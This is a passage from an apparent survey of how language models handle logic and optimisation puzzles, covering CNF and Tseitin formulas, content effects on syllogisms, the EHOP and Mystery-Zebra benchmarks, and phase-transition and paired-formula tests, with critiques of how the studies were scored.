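CNF also makes the pattern harder to see. If a point has lines 1, 2 and 3, the rule "an odd number of these are on" becomes four rows:

```
1 2 3 0
1 -2 -3 0
-1 2 -3 0
-1 -2 3 0
```

Each row rules out one of the four combinations with an even count, and no row mentions odd or even numbers.

Verma used two kinds of network. One was shaped like a ladder, for which a solver can find a short proof. The other was an expander, which has only three lines at each point but connects the points so widely that nobody can separate a large part of the network by cutting just a few lines. For expanders, any proof by the solver's basic method grows exponentially with size. The formulas had nearly the same number of clauses per variable and no clause with more than three literals. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose typically ran into 117 conflicts on a ladder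 and 5,550 on an expander. The models' shares of correct verdicts were as follows:

| Type of formula | Instances | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 60 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Expander (hard for the solver) | 60 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Ladder (easy for the solver) | 60 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 60 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
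| Pigeonhole | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

If puzzles that are harder for solvers were also harder for the models, the models would do better on ladders than on expanders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 points and Mistral by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. The average gap is only 1.7 points (p = 0.74) because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Every model did worst or nearly worst on the random unsatisfiable formulas, though these were easier for Glucose than any other unsatisfiable type except the smallest pigeonhole puzzle.

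By contrast, Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, propose using the length of the shortest proof to understand where models fail. According to Verma, they found that Tseitin formulas on different networks differed substantially in difficulty, but the formulas also differed in length and number of variables.

The test of solver difficulty was weaker than the figures for 60 variables suggest. The models received formulas with only 12 to 30 variables, because their accuracy on larger ones was too low to compare. At 24 variables, Glucose typically had 113 conflicts on an expander and 33 on a ladder. This roughly threefold difference might have little effect on a model even if a fiftyfold difference would matter.

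The study also scored only verdicts, and every formula in the central comparison was unsatisfiable. A model's accuracy on ladders is therefore the share of ladders it called unsatisfiable, however it reached that verdict. Llama 4 called nearly all the random formulas satisfiable, whether they were or not, so its higher score on expanders might come from how those formulas look. Satisfiable Tseitin formulas would help settle this, because switching the rule at a single point from odd to even, or the reverse, makes the puzzle solvable and leaves the file almost unchanged. A model that can detect the contradiction should then change its verdict.

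Missing answers complicate the results further. Mistral gave no usable verdict on 29.2% of all instances and on 58% of the random satisfiable ones, and Verma counted these as wrong. When Mistral did answer a random satisfiable instance, it was right about nine times in ten, so its accuracy of 0.38 on those instances mostly reflects missing verdicts. Verma excluded a fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, because it left 189 of the 243 instances unanswered. The remaining three models come from two developers. Verma, the study's only author, acknowledges that there is no proof that the plans for the accuracy experiments predate the results.

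A further experiment measured how many tokens a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it typically used 8,385 on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, again the opposite of what solver difficulty would predict. It reached the limit on all 28 random unsatisfiable formulas for which it gave a verdict, although Glucose solves these quickly. With twice the limit and larger puzzles, the difference between expanders and ladders was no longer significant.

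Every prompt used DIMACS, so these scores don't show how much the notation itself affected the results. Tseitin formulas would work well for a test comparing DIMACS with English, because one sentence about an odd or even number of lines can replace the four rows for a point. If models did much better with the sentences, the rows probably hid a pattern the models could otherwise use.

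## How world knowledge and familiar problem types change results

Readers of a story about guests or houses can use world knowledge to fill in conditions that the text leaves out, such as that nobody sits on two chairs at once. A bare formula has to include these conditions explicitly, and a puzzle may need hundreds of them. In the Zebra puzzle, five neighbours differ in nationality, pet, drink, cigarette brand and house colour, and the task is to work out who owns the zebra. In CNF, with one variable for each pairing of the 25 items with the five houses, the puzzle has 125 variables and needs 525 clauses before any clues are added. Of these, 25 give every item a house, 250 keep an item from being in two houses, and 250 keep two items of the same kind, such as two pets, out of the same house.

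World knowledge can also contradict a puzzle's premises. The premises "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals" imply that whales walk. A model asked only whether this conclusion follows should accept it, even though its training data suggests that whales swim.

Finally, a model may recognise the problem itself and remember a standard method or even the answer. This helps if the puzzle is unchanged but hurts if someone has altered a rule.

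World knowledge is of little help with stories built on random formulas, like those in *SATQuest*. A random process picked the cookies and textures in each clause, so nothing a model knows about baking predicts the solution. Suppose a puzzle has one solution and a model adds an assumption unrelated to the formula, such as "if Ana comes, so does Ben". This assumption is false in one of the four combinations of the two guests, so it rules out the solution about a quarter of the time. Three such assumptions about different guests would leave the solution intact with probability (3/4)³, or about 42%. To measure how knowledge affects results, researchers need puzzles whose content is related to the answer.

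### Content effects in people and models

Psychologists call it a content effect when the subject of a problem changes people's answers although the logic stays the same. The classic example is the selection task, which Peter Wason described in 1968. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule, so the answer is A and 7. Most people get this wrong, and many choose A and 4. More people chose the right cards when Wason and Shapiro (1971) used a rule about towns and means of transport instead.

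Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) found that wording also matters in puzzles that take many steps. They compared versions of the Tower of Hanoi, in which people move discs between pegs, with monster stories that allow exactly the same moves. Some versions took people many times as long as others because the rules were harder to learn and apply. A format gap can therefore arise even when people understand every rule.

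Language models show content effects too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews earlier evidence, including work by Lampinen and colleagues (2024) on the selection task and on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that accuracy on the selection task depended on what the rule was about. The models' errors looked more like matching bias, which means choosing the cards that the rule mentions, than like confirmation bias, which means choosing the cards that could support it. Both biases lead to A and 4 in Wason's example. With the rule "if there is a vowel, there is no even number", matching still leads to A and 4, which is now correct, but confirmation leads to A and 7. Matching bias is a response to the words in the rule, so not every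 effect of wording comes from world knowledge.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) made the widest recent comparison in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*. They gave 14 models 40 syllogisms in four versions each, using ordinary words or nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", with the premises in either order. They define belief bias as a model's accuracy where logic and plausibility agree, minus its accuracy where they conflict. This bias ranged from +46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B to −13.7 for Gemma 3 27B. Four models were within two points of zero, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B.

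The large values are misleading, because the nonsense versions count as "unbelievable". As a result, 64 of the 82 cases without a conflict are invalid arguments, while 58 of the 78 cases with a conflict are valid ones. A model that rejected every argument would score a belief bias of +52 without holding any beliefs. The published precision and recall allow a rough correction. The last column shows the bias to expect from a model that accepts valid and invalid arguments at its own overall rates but ignores what they are about:

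| Model | Valid arguments accepted (%) | Reported bias | Expected without any content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2 | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 42.8 | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | +1.4 | +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1 | −13.7 | −25 |

Most of the apparent bias in the first three models comes from their tendency to answer "incorrect". Gemma tends to answer "correct", and may well be biased towards plausible conclusions despite its negative score.

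A fairer measure balances the groups being compared. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes one from this research competition on syllogisms, whose organisers sort arguments by both validity and plausibility. They average two accuracy differences, one between valid and invalid arguments (balanced for plausibility) and one between plausible and implausible arguments (balanced for validity). Another simple check is whether a model gives the same verdict when nonsense words replace the ordinary ones. In the data of Poddar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 99.2% of the syllogisms and Llama 3.1 8B for 75.6%. The best models of 2025 therefore had almost no content effect on these short arguments.

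Reasoning at length can remove the effect in weaker models, depending on how they reason. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted models to work step by step in at most 512 tokens. The models often wrote arguments that looked logical but still ended at the plausible conclusion. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports a better outcome for orderings, such as American states ranked by population. When the ranking in the prompt reversed the real one, models tended to follow the real one if they answered immediately, but their accuracy recovered if they reasoned first. Qwen3-32B needed more reasoning for items further apart in the ranking.

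Strong models can still fail when a longer text makes a mistake seem plausible. Claude Opus 5 failed this way on the laboratory puzzles by Zeevi and colleagues, but did much better once the prompt stated a condition that the model had not supplied on its own.

### Everyday versions of textbook problems

The best test of recognition is EHOP, short for Everyday Hard Optimization Problems, by Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*. It presents the same instances in the language of a computer science textbook and as practical tasks, which the researchers call costumes. It covers three problems:

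| Problem | Textbook task | Costumes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible, so that connected points differ | Keep friends in different student groups; invite former couples to different parties; put taekwondo opponents in different warm-up rooms |
| Knapsack | Pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit | Choose customers for a lemonade stand; choose sights in Paris; choose party decorations |
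| Travelling salesman | Find the shortest round trip through all cities | Order daily tasks; order physical exercises; seat diplomats around a table |

These problems have a best solution, unlike SAT puzzles, and an answer counts as correct only if it is optimal. The main test set has 150 random instances of each problem, each with 4 to 9 points or cities, or 4 to 24 items.

The versions differ somewhat in length. With ten connections, a colouring instance takes about 184 words in textbook form, 216 as student groups and 299 as parties. Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that length can't explain the differences in accuracy. One result supports this. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it solved 55.3% of the student-group instances and 54.0% of the party instances, although the party texts are much longer.

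GPT-4o attempted the problems in several ways. In one, it reasoned step by step and gave the answer itself. In another, it wrote a Python program that expressed the problem as an integer linear program, a set of linear conditions on whole numbers. The solver Gurobi then found the best solution, and GPT-4o translated the result back into an answer. The researchers also built a second test set from instances that simple shortcuts don't solve, such as always travelling to the nearest unvisited city. This table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on the textbook versions, in per cent, and how many points it gained or lost with everyday wording and with the harder instances:

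| | Colouring | Knapsack | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step by step: textbook** | 60.7 | 48.0 | 31.3 |
| Everyday wording | −6.5 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| Harder instances | −35.7 | −30.0 | −6.6 |
| **With a solver: textbook** | 56.0 | 89.3 | 86.0 |
| Everyday wording | −43.8 | −7.5 | −37.1 |
| Harder instances | +4.0 | +2.7 | +1.3 |

When GPT-4o did the search itself, harder instances lowered its accuracy far more than everyday wording did. The losses from everyday wording were 1.8 and 1.7 points, or fewer than three of the 150 instances. When Gurobi did the search, harder instances made no difference, but everyday wording lowered accuracy by up to 43.8 points. Those losses must come from modelling, which means turning a description into variables, conditions and a goal, or from translating the result back.

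A model may solve a story puzzle but fail to describe it to a solver, because the two tasks need different things. It can solve a small graph-colouring instance by putting students into groups one after another, without recognising the problem as graph colouring. A program has to cover all possible groupings at once, which is easier to write if the model remembers the standard formulation. Duchnowski and colleagues likewise suggest that recognising a problem affects how well a model translates it into code.

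#### Where the programs went wrong

The full results in the paper's appendix show that understanding the story was only part of the difficulty. With the solver, GPT-4o solved 26.0% of the instances about student groups, 10.0% of those about parties and 0.7% of those about taekwondo. In the taekwondo version, 98.7% of the programs failed to run. Excluding that version, the average loss on colouring would still be 38 points, so these crashes don't explain all of it.

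In the other two versions, about half of the answers kept the right people apart but used too many groups or parties, which made them valid but not optimal. Gurobi finds the best solution to whatever program it receives, so GPT-4o usually encoded correctly who had to be apart, and the mistake was in how it expressed the goal, in an extra restriction, or in how it interpreted the solver's result. When the task was to seat the diplomats, 44.0% of the answers were also valid but not optimal.

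The programming language also mattered. When GPT-4o wrote the problems as LP files, a plain notation for linear programs, instead of Python, the loss on colouring shrank from 43.8 points to 8.0. On knapsack, the story version scored 99.5% and the textbook version 98.7%. On the travelling salesman, too many files failed to run for a useful comparison. GPT-4o read the same stories and used the same solver in both cases, so much of the 43.8-point loss reflects the Python programs it wrote rather than how hard the stories are to understand.

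In a further test, GPT-4o received a hint naming the problem that the task might resemble. With the solver, its accuracy on the student groups rose from 26.0% to 62.7%, which is good evidence that failing to recognise the problem had caused many of the modelling errors in that story. The same hint raised accuracy only slightly on the lemonade stand (84.7% to 88.0%) and lowered it on textbook colouring (56.0% to 48.0%) and the diplomats (54.0% to 46.7%). These comparisons use the appendix's results for each version of the puzzle, because the paper's table on hints compares one version with a hint to the average of three without.

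Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest exception to the rule that textbook versions are easier. With the solver, its accuracy on colouring was 14.0% for the textbook version and 20.7 points higher for the everyday versions. On the textbook version, 46.7% of its programs failed to run, compared with an average of about 18% on the everyday versions. These failures explain only part of the gap, because among the programs that did run, it solved 26% of the textbook instances and 42% of the everyday ones. A textbook problem may prompt a model to write a more ambitious standard program, which doesn't help if the program contains mistakes, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

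#### Reasoning models

Duchnowski and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking mode of Qwen3-32B, and searched their reasoning for the name of the textbook problem. The table shows how often the name appeared with textbook wording and with everyday wording, followed by the change in accuracy between the two:

| | Colouring | Knapsack | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, answering directly | 93% → 97%; −2.9 | 86% → 79%; −0.3 | 97% → 46%; −12.0 |
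| Qwen3-32B, answering directly | 58% → 78%; +0.3 | 10% → 9%; −1.4 | 14% → 8%; −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a solver | 100% → 99%; +5.8 | 86% → 51%; +1.3 | 100% → 70%; −5.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, with a solver | 100% → 100%; +2.9 | 100% → 36%; −8.0 | 87% → 56%; −12.2 |

Accuracy fell by more than three points in four cases, and in all four the models named the problem much less often than with textbook wording. Where they named it about as often, or more often, accuracy hardly fell. This fits the idea that everyday wording lowers accuracy by making a familiar problem harder to recognize. DeepSeek-R1 on knapsack with a solver is an exception, since it named the problem less often without losing accuracy. Searching for the problem's name is also a rough measure, because a model can use the right method without naming it.

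Accuracy differs widely between stories, which the averages don't show. When it answered directly, DeepSeek-R1 solved 62.7% of the knapsack instances in textbook form, 52.0% of those about lemonade, and 80.7% of those about decorations.

DeepSeek-R1 lost 12 points on the travelling salesman problem in everyday wording because more of its answers were unusable. Every answer it completed was optimal, in both textbook and everyday wording. The researchers read 100 of its failures from all the problems it had answered directly, and in 93 it had reached the limit of about 10,000 tokens before settling on an answer. Everyday wording made it reach the limit more often, perhaps because it spent longer working out what kind of problem it had. A higher limit might have removed the gap.

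### A familiar problem with a different rule

EHOP also includes "inverted" versions, which change the rules of the problem. In inverted colouring, points that are *not* connected must have different colours. In inverted knapsack, the task is to pack the least valuable items that reach a minimum weight, and in inverted travelling salesman, it is to find the longest route. These are new problems in familiar language, so their scores don't belong in a comparison of formats.

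However, the researchers kept the search equally hard. For colouring, they replaced each network with its complement, which connects exactly the points that were not connected before. This cancels out the reversed rule, so the same colourings are correct. Even so, GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy fell from 60.7% to 1.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 38.0%.

The inverted problems come in costumes too, and these do allow a comparison of formats, because the rule is the same in every column of this table. It shows accuracy on inverted colouring, in per cent:

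| | Textbook | Student groups | Parties | Taekwondo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 1.3 | 46.0 | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o, with a solver | 14.7 | 40.7 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, answering directly | 38.0 | 86.7 | 79.3 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a solver | 51.3 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 98.7 |

On the inverted versions of the problems in EHOP, models do better with everyday wording than with textbook wording in 11 of 12 comparisons, often by 40 points or more. This is the paper's strongest evidence that presenting a problem as a story can help. The summary tables omit this result because they show the inverted versions only in textbook form.

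This is probably partly because textbook language makes models follow the usual rule. Duchnowski and colleagues checked how many of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the ordinary rule. The averages were 10% for one prompting method and 16% for the solver, and they conclude that overlooking a word doesn't fully explain the errors. But these averages include knapsack and the travelling salesman, where the share is close to zero. For colouring alone, it was 40.7% when GPT-4o reasoned step by step and 46.5% with the solver. Some of these matches may be chance, since the networks are small, but solving the familiar problem by mistake looks like a major cause of failure on colouring.

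The stories also give reasons for the changed rule, some more natural than others. The teacher wants groups of friends to have fun together, which is easy to accept. The party host wants to make things as awkward as possible, and the tournament organiser puts opponents in the same room to raise the tension. GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy falls in that order, from 46.0% to 15.3% to 4.0%. With only three stories this could be a coincidence, but we would expect this pattern if world knowledge helps when it agrees with the rule.

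### Famous puzzles with new words

A model can answer a puzzle from memory if the puzzle and its solution appear on many websites. Researchers test for this by changing the words and keeping the logic. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues renamed the actions in Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks. Xie and colleagues (2024) altered puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Accuracy fell sharply in both cases, but the models tested are now several generations old.

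Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, applied the idea to two famous five-house puzzles, the Zebra puzzle and the closely related Einstein's puzzle. Their benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, contains each original puzzle and 19 altered versions of it. One version only rewords the clues in a uniform style. Fifteen replace between one and all five of the categories, so drinks might become hobbies. The last three keep the categories but replace every item, so a yellow house might become azure.

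The models had to fill in a grid of 25 cells, and the score is the share of cells they got right. Placing each item at random within its category gives 20% on average. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. They fell to about chance when all five categories were replaced, or when every item was replaced within its category. DeepSeek-R1 did well until more than two categories were replaced. On the Zebra puzzle, the best score was 97%, by GPT-4o-mini on the reworded version. After two categories were replaced, only DeepSeek-R1 was still significantly better than chance.

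Beyer and Reed also asked about the position of one item at a time. Averaging their results over the 25 items of the Einstein puzzle gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 84 | 34 |
| Reworded | 85 | 77 | 40 |
| New items, same categories | 24 | 36 | 47 |
| New categories | 36 | 35 | 31 |

The two GPT models lost little accuracy when only the phrasing changed, but lost most of it when the nouns changed. Llama started with lower accuracy and did no worse with new items than with the original ones. Each of the last two rows is based on a single altered puzzle, so the differences between them mean little.

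Memory is the obvious explanation, and DeepSeek-R1's errors support it. When only some categories were new, it made no mistakes in the rows that kept their original words, only in the altered ones. Solving the puzzle requires clues that link the categories, so errors in one row should spread to others unless the model can fill in the original rows by remembering the published solution.

The altered puzzles are also vaguer than the originals. The original Zebra puzzle places the green house "immediately to the right of" the ivory one, but in the new wording the person who likes green is "to the right of" the person who likes ivory. If this can mean anywhere to the right, the puzzle has a second solution, in which the houses are ordered ivory, blue, red, green and yellow, and the Ukrainian, not the Japanese, owns the zebra. Similarly, "next to" becomes "on the left or right of", which is literally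 true of any two different houses. The printed prompt doesn't specify that these phrases refer to neighbours, and Beyer and Reed count it as an error when a model reads "to the left" as "somewhere to the left".

The vague clues may have lowered accuracy on the versions with new nouns, even though the GPT models did well on the reworded version with the same vague clues and the original nouns. A model that has memorized the famous puzzle can interpret the clues as requiring adjacent houses, but new nouns may take that help away. The drop in accuracy can therefore reflect the loss of both the memorized answer and the clues' intended meaning. Restoring "immediately" and "next to" in all the altered versions would separate these two effects.

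Another weakness of the Zebra results is that the answer key for single items may contain mistakes. The step-by-step solution in the paper's appendix puts both the Spaniard and the Japanese in the fifth house, which is impossible.

Newly generated puzzles test how well models solve puzzles they haven't memorized. On new puzzles with five categories and five houses, Llama 3.3 70B filled in 34% of the cells correctly, which is better than chance but far from a solution. Beyer and Reed found that the open models scored about the same on the altered famous puzzles as on new ones of the same size, which suggests that changing the words removed most of the advantage of having seen the puzzle before.

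All the models tested on EHOP and Mystery-Zebra date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat of either test with the leading models of 2026. The best models show almost no content effects on syllogisms, which suggests that changing a puzzle's nouns would reduce newer models' accuracy less. The inverted colouring problems would be a harder test, because they keep the familiar words but the remembered rule is wrong.

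## What stays hard when the text is easy to read

A model that reads every clause correctly and adds no assumptions still has to find a solution. The work this takes depends on the number of variables and on how tightly the clauses constrain them. Researchers can vary both without making any single clause harder to read, so they can use puzzle size to test whether models fail at search.

### Where random formulas become hard

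There are about 34 million possible assignments for 25 variables and about a quadrillion for 50. The clauses decide how many of these are solutions. A three-literal clause excludes one assignment in eight, because only one of the eight combinations of its variables makes all three literals false. A random formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has an average of

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

solutions, as *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of automatically generated reasoning tests, explains. With 25 variables, 60 clauses leave about 11,000 solutions on average, 100 clauses leave about 53, and 150 leave fewer than one.

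This average drops below one only at about 5.19 clauses per variable, because a few formulas with a great many solutions pull it up. Most large random formulas become unsatisfiable well before that. Nearly all of them have a solution just below a ratio of about 4.26, and nearly none do just above it, an abrupt change that researchers call a phase transition. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proves that at 4.268 clauses per variable, the probability of a solution shrinks to zero as formulas grow. Nobody has yet proved that the transition settles at one fixed ratio.

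Formulas are hardest for solvers near the transition. With few clauses, there are so many solutions that most guesses lead to one. With many clauses, a wrong guess soon causes a conflict. In between, a solver can take many more steps before a wrong guess leads to a conflict. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how size affects language models on such formulas. They first ran the solver MiniSat on random formulas with 75 variables, and the typical number of decisions peaked near 4.26 clauses per variable.

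### Longer formulas also take more reading

If a model's accuracy falls sharply with size in every format, confusing stories cannot be the main cause. But the model may still be misreading clauses, because larger formulas have more of them. At four clauses per variable, a formula with 5 variables has 20 clauses and one with 50 has 200. Suppose a model misreads one clause in 200 on average, whatever the format, and any misreading spoils its answer. Even with a perfect search, it would solve about 90% of the small puzzles but only 37% of the large ones.

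The phase transition offers a way to tell the two causes apart. Adding clauses while keeping the number of variables fixed always makes the text longer, but it makes the search harder only up to about 4.26 clauses per variable, after which the search gets easier. A model limited by search should therefore do worst near the transition and improve beyond it, while a model limited by reading should keep getting worse.

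The first experiment by Zhang and colleagues had almost the right design for this. They generated 320 random formulas at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5, all with 75 variables. They prompted the models for a step-by-step solution, a verdict, a satisfying assignment if one existed, and the numbers of decisions and conflicts. Neither pattern appeared clearly, because most of the 12 models called almost every formula satisfiable.

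### High scores from always answering "satisfiable"

Most models in this experiment were right nearly 100% of the time at a ratio of 3.5 and almost never at 5.0 and above. A program that printed "satisfiable" without reading the formula would get the same results, since nearly all formulas have a solution at 3.5 and nearly none do at 5.0 and above.

Ordinary measures of accuracy can hide this. If 90% of the formulas in a test are satisfiable, a model that always answers "satisfiable" is right 90% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of satisfiable formulas the model identifies with the share of its "satisfiable" answers that are correct, is even higher, at about 95%.

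OpenAI's GPT-5 and o1 were the clearest exceptions. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the number of clauses rose, but this decline came later and was much more gradual than the actual drop in the share of satisfiable puzzles. o1 tended to answer "unsatisfiable", which raised its accuracy at high clause-to-variable ratios and lowered it at a ratio of 3.5.

The models' own counts of decisions and conflicts showed no peak near 4.26, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reported a marked increase, but its verdicts didn't follow the transition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the counts are largely a product of the text the model generates and don't reflect any internal backtracking.

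A second experiment used only unsatisfiable formulas, so answering "satisfiable" no longer earned any credit. It included 70 formulas at each of 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables, with ratios between 3.5 and 4.0, though only o1 went up to 140. The share of correct verdicts fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables onwards. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the general-purpose models, many of which failed on almost all the larger formulas.

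These results show that bias becomes a serious problem at larger sizes, but not why. A model may look for a contradiction, fail to find one and default to "satisfiable", or it may search less when the formula is long. The formulas are also unusual. At these ratios most large random formulas have a solution, so the researchers had to discard those and keep the few that have none.

### Pairs that differ by one edit

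To make the test fairer, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a nearly identical satisfiable one and, as in *SATQuest*, gave credit for a pair only if the model judged both formulas correctly. To create the satisfiable version, a program flipped the sign of one literal. If the formula still had no solution, the program replaced a literal with another variable or deleted a clause. In the five-clause dinner party, the last row, "-1 2 0", means that Ben comes if Ana does. Adding a minus sign changes it to "-1 -2 0", which means that Ana and Ben cannot both come, and the guest list of Ana and Cleo works again.

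The satisfiable twin is also hard to solve by guessing. Any solution must violate the original form of the edited clause, because otherwise it would also solve the unsatisfiable formula. This fixes the values of three variables, which excludes at least seven-eighths of all assignments.

Paired scores were close to 1 for the smallest formulas and fell steadily with size. At 25 or more variables, models without reasoning training usually had paired scores below 0.2, while their ordinary accuracy stayed around 50%. Guessing with a preference for one answer would produce similar figures.

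GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables, so it could tell most of the twins apart. At 50 variables it scored 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished in time. The 0.35 must cover only finished runs, because counting unfinished runs as wrong would have capped the score at about 0.20. Counting them that way would lower the 0.35 to 0.07 or less. The decline is real in that GPT-5 usually failed to answer in time, but a longer time limit might have helped.

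Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-5 to test their scoring on a different problem, colouring networks of 30 points. GPT-5 got 77% of the individual verdicts right, but it got both verdicts right in only 60% of the pairs. They take this as a sign that ordinary accuracy overstates reasoning. The lower number is weak evidence for that, because a model that is right 77% of the time on each twin, independently, will be right on both 59% of the time.

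#### Two-literal formulas

The models did better on formulas with two literals per clause. The researchers tested 70 pairs at each of five sizes up to 50 variables. GPT-5's paired score stayed high at every size. The score for DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all pairs with more than 10 variables.

This doesn't by itself show that search is the obstacle, because two-literal formulas with the same number of variables are usually much shorter as well as logically easier. Their phase transition is at one clause per variable, so a formula near it with 50 variables has about 100 literals. The three-literal pairs with 25 variables have between 260 and 300. To match that length near the transition, the two-literal formulas would need 130 to 150 variables.

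Es-sebbani and colleagues held the reading load more nearly constant by giving seven models puzzles from several two-literal families with the same number of clauses. At 50 clauses, ImplicationCycle and EquivalenceCore were hardest on average, followed by Backbone, and MonoBridge was easiest. So a puzzle's logical structure affects accuracy even when the amount of text barely changes. But part of ImplicationCycle's difficulty may come from a bias toward answering "satisfiable", since all its puzzles are unsatisfiable.

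### The same puzzle as a network and as a packing problem

Zhang and colleagues used the three-literal pairs to compare formulas with vertex cover and packing problems. Converting a formula into either type of problem does not change the answer.

In vertex cover, a limited number of chosen points has to touch every line in a network. One textbook method turns the four-clause dinner party into such a network as follows:

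1. Each literal in each condition gets its own point, which makes eight points.
2. A line joins the two points of each condition, such as "Ana comes" and "Ben comes" in condition 1.
3. A line also joins any two points that contradict each other, such as "Ana comes" in condition 1 and "Ana stays away" in condition 2. There are now nine lines.
4. The question is whether four points are enough to cover them all.

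Each condition's own line needs at least one chosen point, so making four choices for four conditions leaves exactly one point per condition unchosen. No two unchosen points can contradict each other, because the line between them would be uncovered. The unchosen points therefore describe a guest list that meets every condition. Leaving "Ana comes", "Cleo comes", "Ben stays away" and a second "Ana comes" unchosen gives the familiar solution. A condition with three literals becomes a triangle, from which two points must be chosen.

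The second conversion turns the formula into a three-dimensional packing problem whose pieces all fit if and only if the formula has a solution. In an invented example, a box has three layers, one for each guest. Each layer has two rows, "comes" and "stays away", and each row has four cells, one for each condition. Each layer must hold a bar four cells long, which fills one row and rules out that answer. Each condition also has a small cube, which must go into that condition's cell in a row that matches one of its literals.

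If Ana and Cleo come and Ben does not, the bars fill Ana's "stays away" row, Ben's "comes" row and Cleo's "stays away" row. The cube for condition 2 can't go into Ana's "stays away" row, but it fits in the free cell in Cleo's "comes" row. The other three cubes also fit. With the fifth condition added, no placement of the bars leaves room for every cube.

#### What the matching verdicts mean

Across all models, the verdict on the formula matched the one on the vertex cover problem in 75.3% of cases and the one on the packing problem in 80.2%.

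Bias alone could produce that much agreement. A model that answers "satisfiable" 89% of the time, regardless of the puzzle, will give the same answer twice about 80% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80.

When the verdicts on the two versions of a puzzle disagree, exactly one is right, so the disagreements determine the accuracy gap between formats. For vertex cover, the verdicts disagreed in 24.7% of cases and the formula verdict was right in 73% of those, so accuracy was about 11 points higher on formulas. For packing, the formula verdict was right in 53% of the disagreements, so the gap was only about 1 point.

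These averages include many models that were mostly guessing. GPT-5 could solve many of the formulas, and its score dropped much more. With 25 variables, its paired score fell from 0.79 on formulas to about 0.27 on vertex cover, close to the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Reasoning models also had lower paired scores on packing than on formulas.

Both versions have the same logical answer, but the network takes much longer to write out. The textbook method above turns a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses into a network of 300 points and about 1,200 lines. Other methods need fewer lines, but the network is still much longer than the formula. A model that recognised the triangles as clauses could translate the network back and solve the original puzzle; otherwise, it would have to choose among 300 points instead of setting 25 variables. GPT-5's drop could therefore come from the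 extra reading, a harder search or both.

### Sentences with different worst-case difficulty

Another way to vary the logic is to change what the sentences can express. In *Natural Language Satisfiability*, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) built puzzles from five sets of simple English sentence patterns. The task is to decide whether all the sentences in a puzzle can be true together. For each set, computer scientists can prove how fast the effort needed to decide this may grow, in the worst case, as puzzles get larger.

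The researchers trained T5-large, a small language model from before the chatbot era, first on 120,000 puzzles of one type and then on 120,000 of every type. Its accuracy on new puzzles, in per cent, was as follows:

| Example of a sentence | Worst-case difficulty | Trained on one type | Trained on all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some non-artist is not a beekeeper | Low, like two-literal formulas | 88.3 | 86.7 |
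| Every artist who is not a musician is a writer | NP-complete, like three-literal formulas | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Every carpenter admires some writer | Exponential time | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician | Exponential time | 75.1 | 83.3 |
| Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him | At least as hard as the two above | 70.1 | 82.2 |

In the first column of scores, accuracy falls as the logic gets harder. The puzzles came from the region where between 35% and 65% of random examples are satisfiable, so the model couldn't do well just by counting sentences. But the third and fourth types have the same worst-case difficulty and still differ by 4.4 points, probably because the fourth type's sentences are harder to read.

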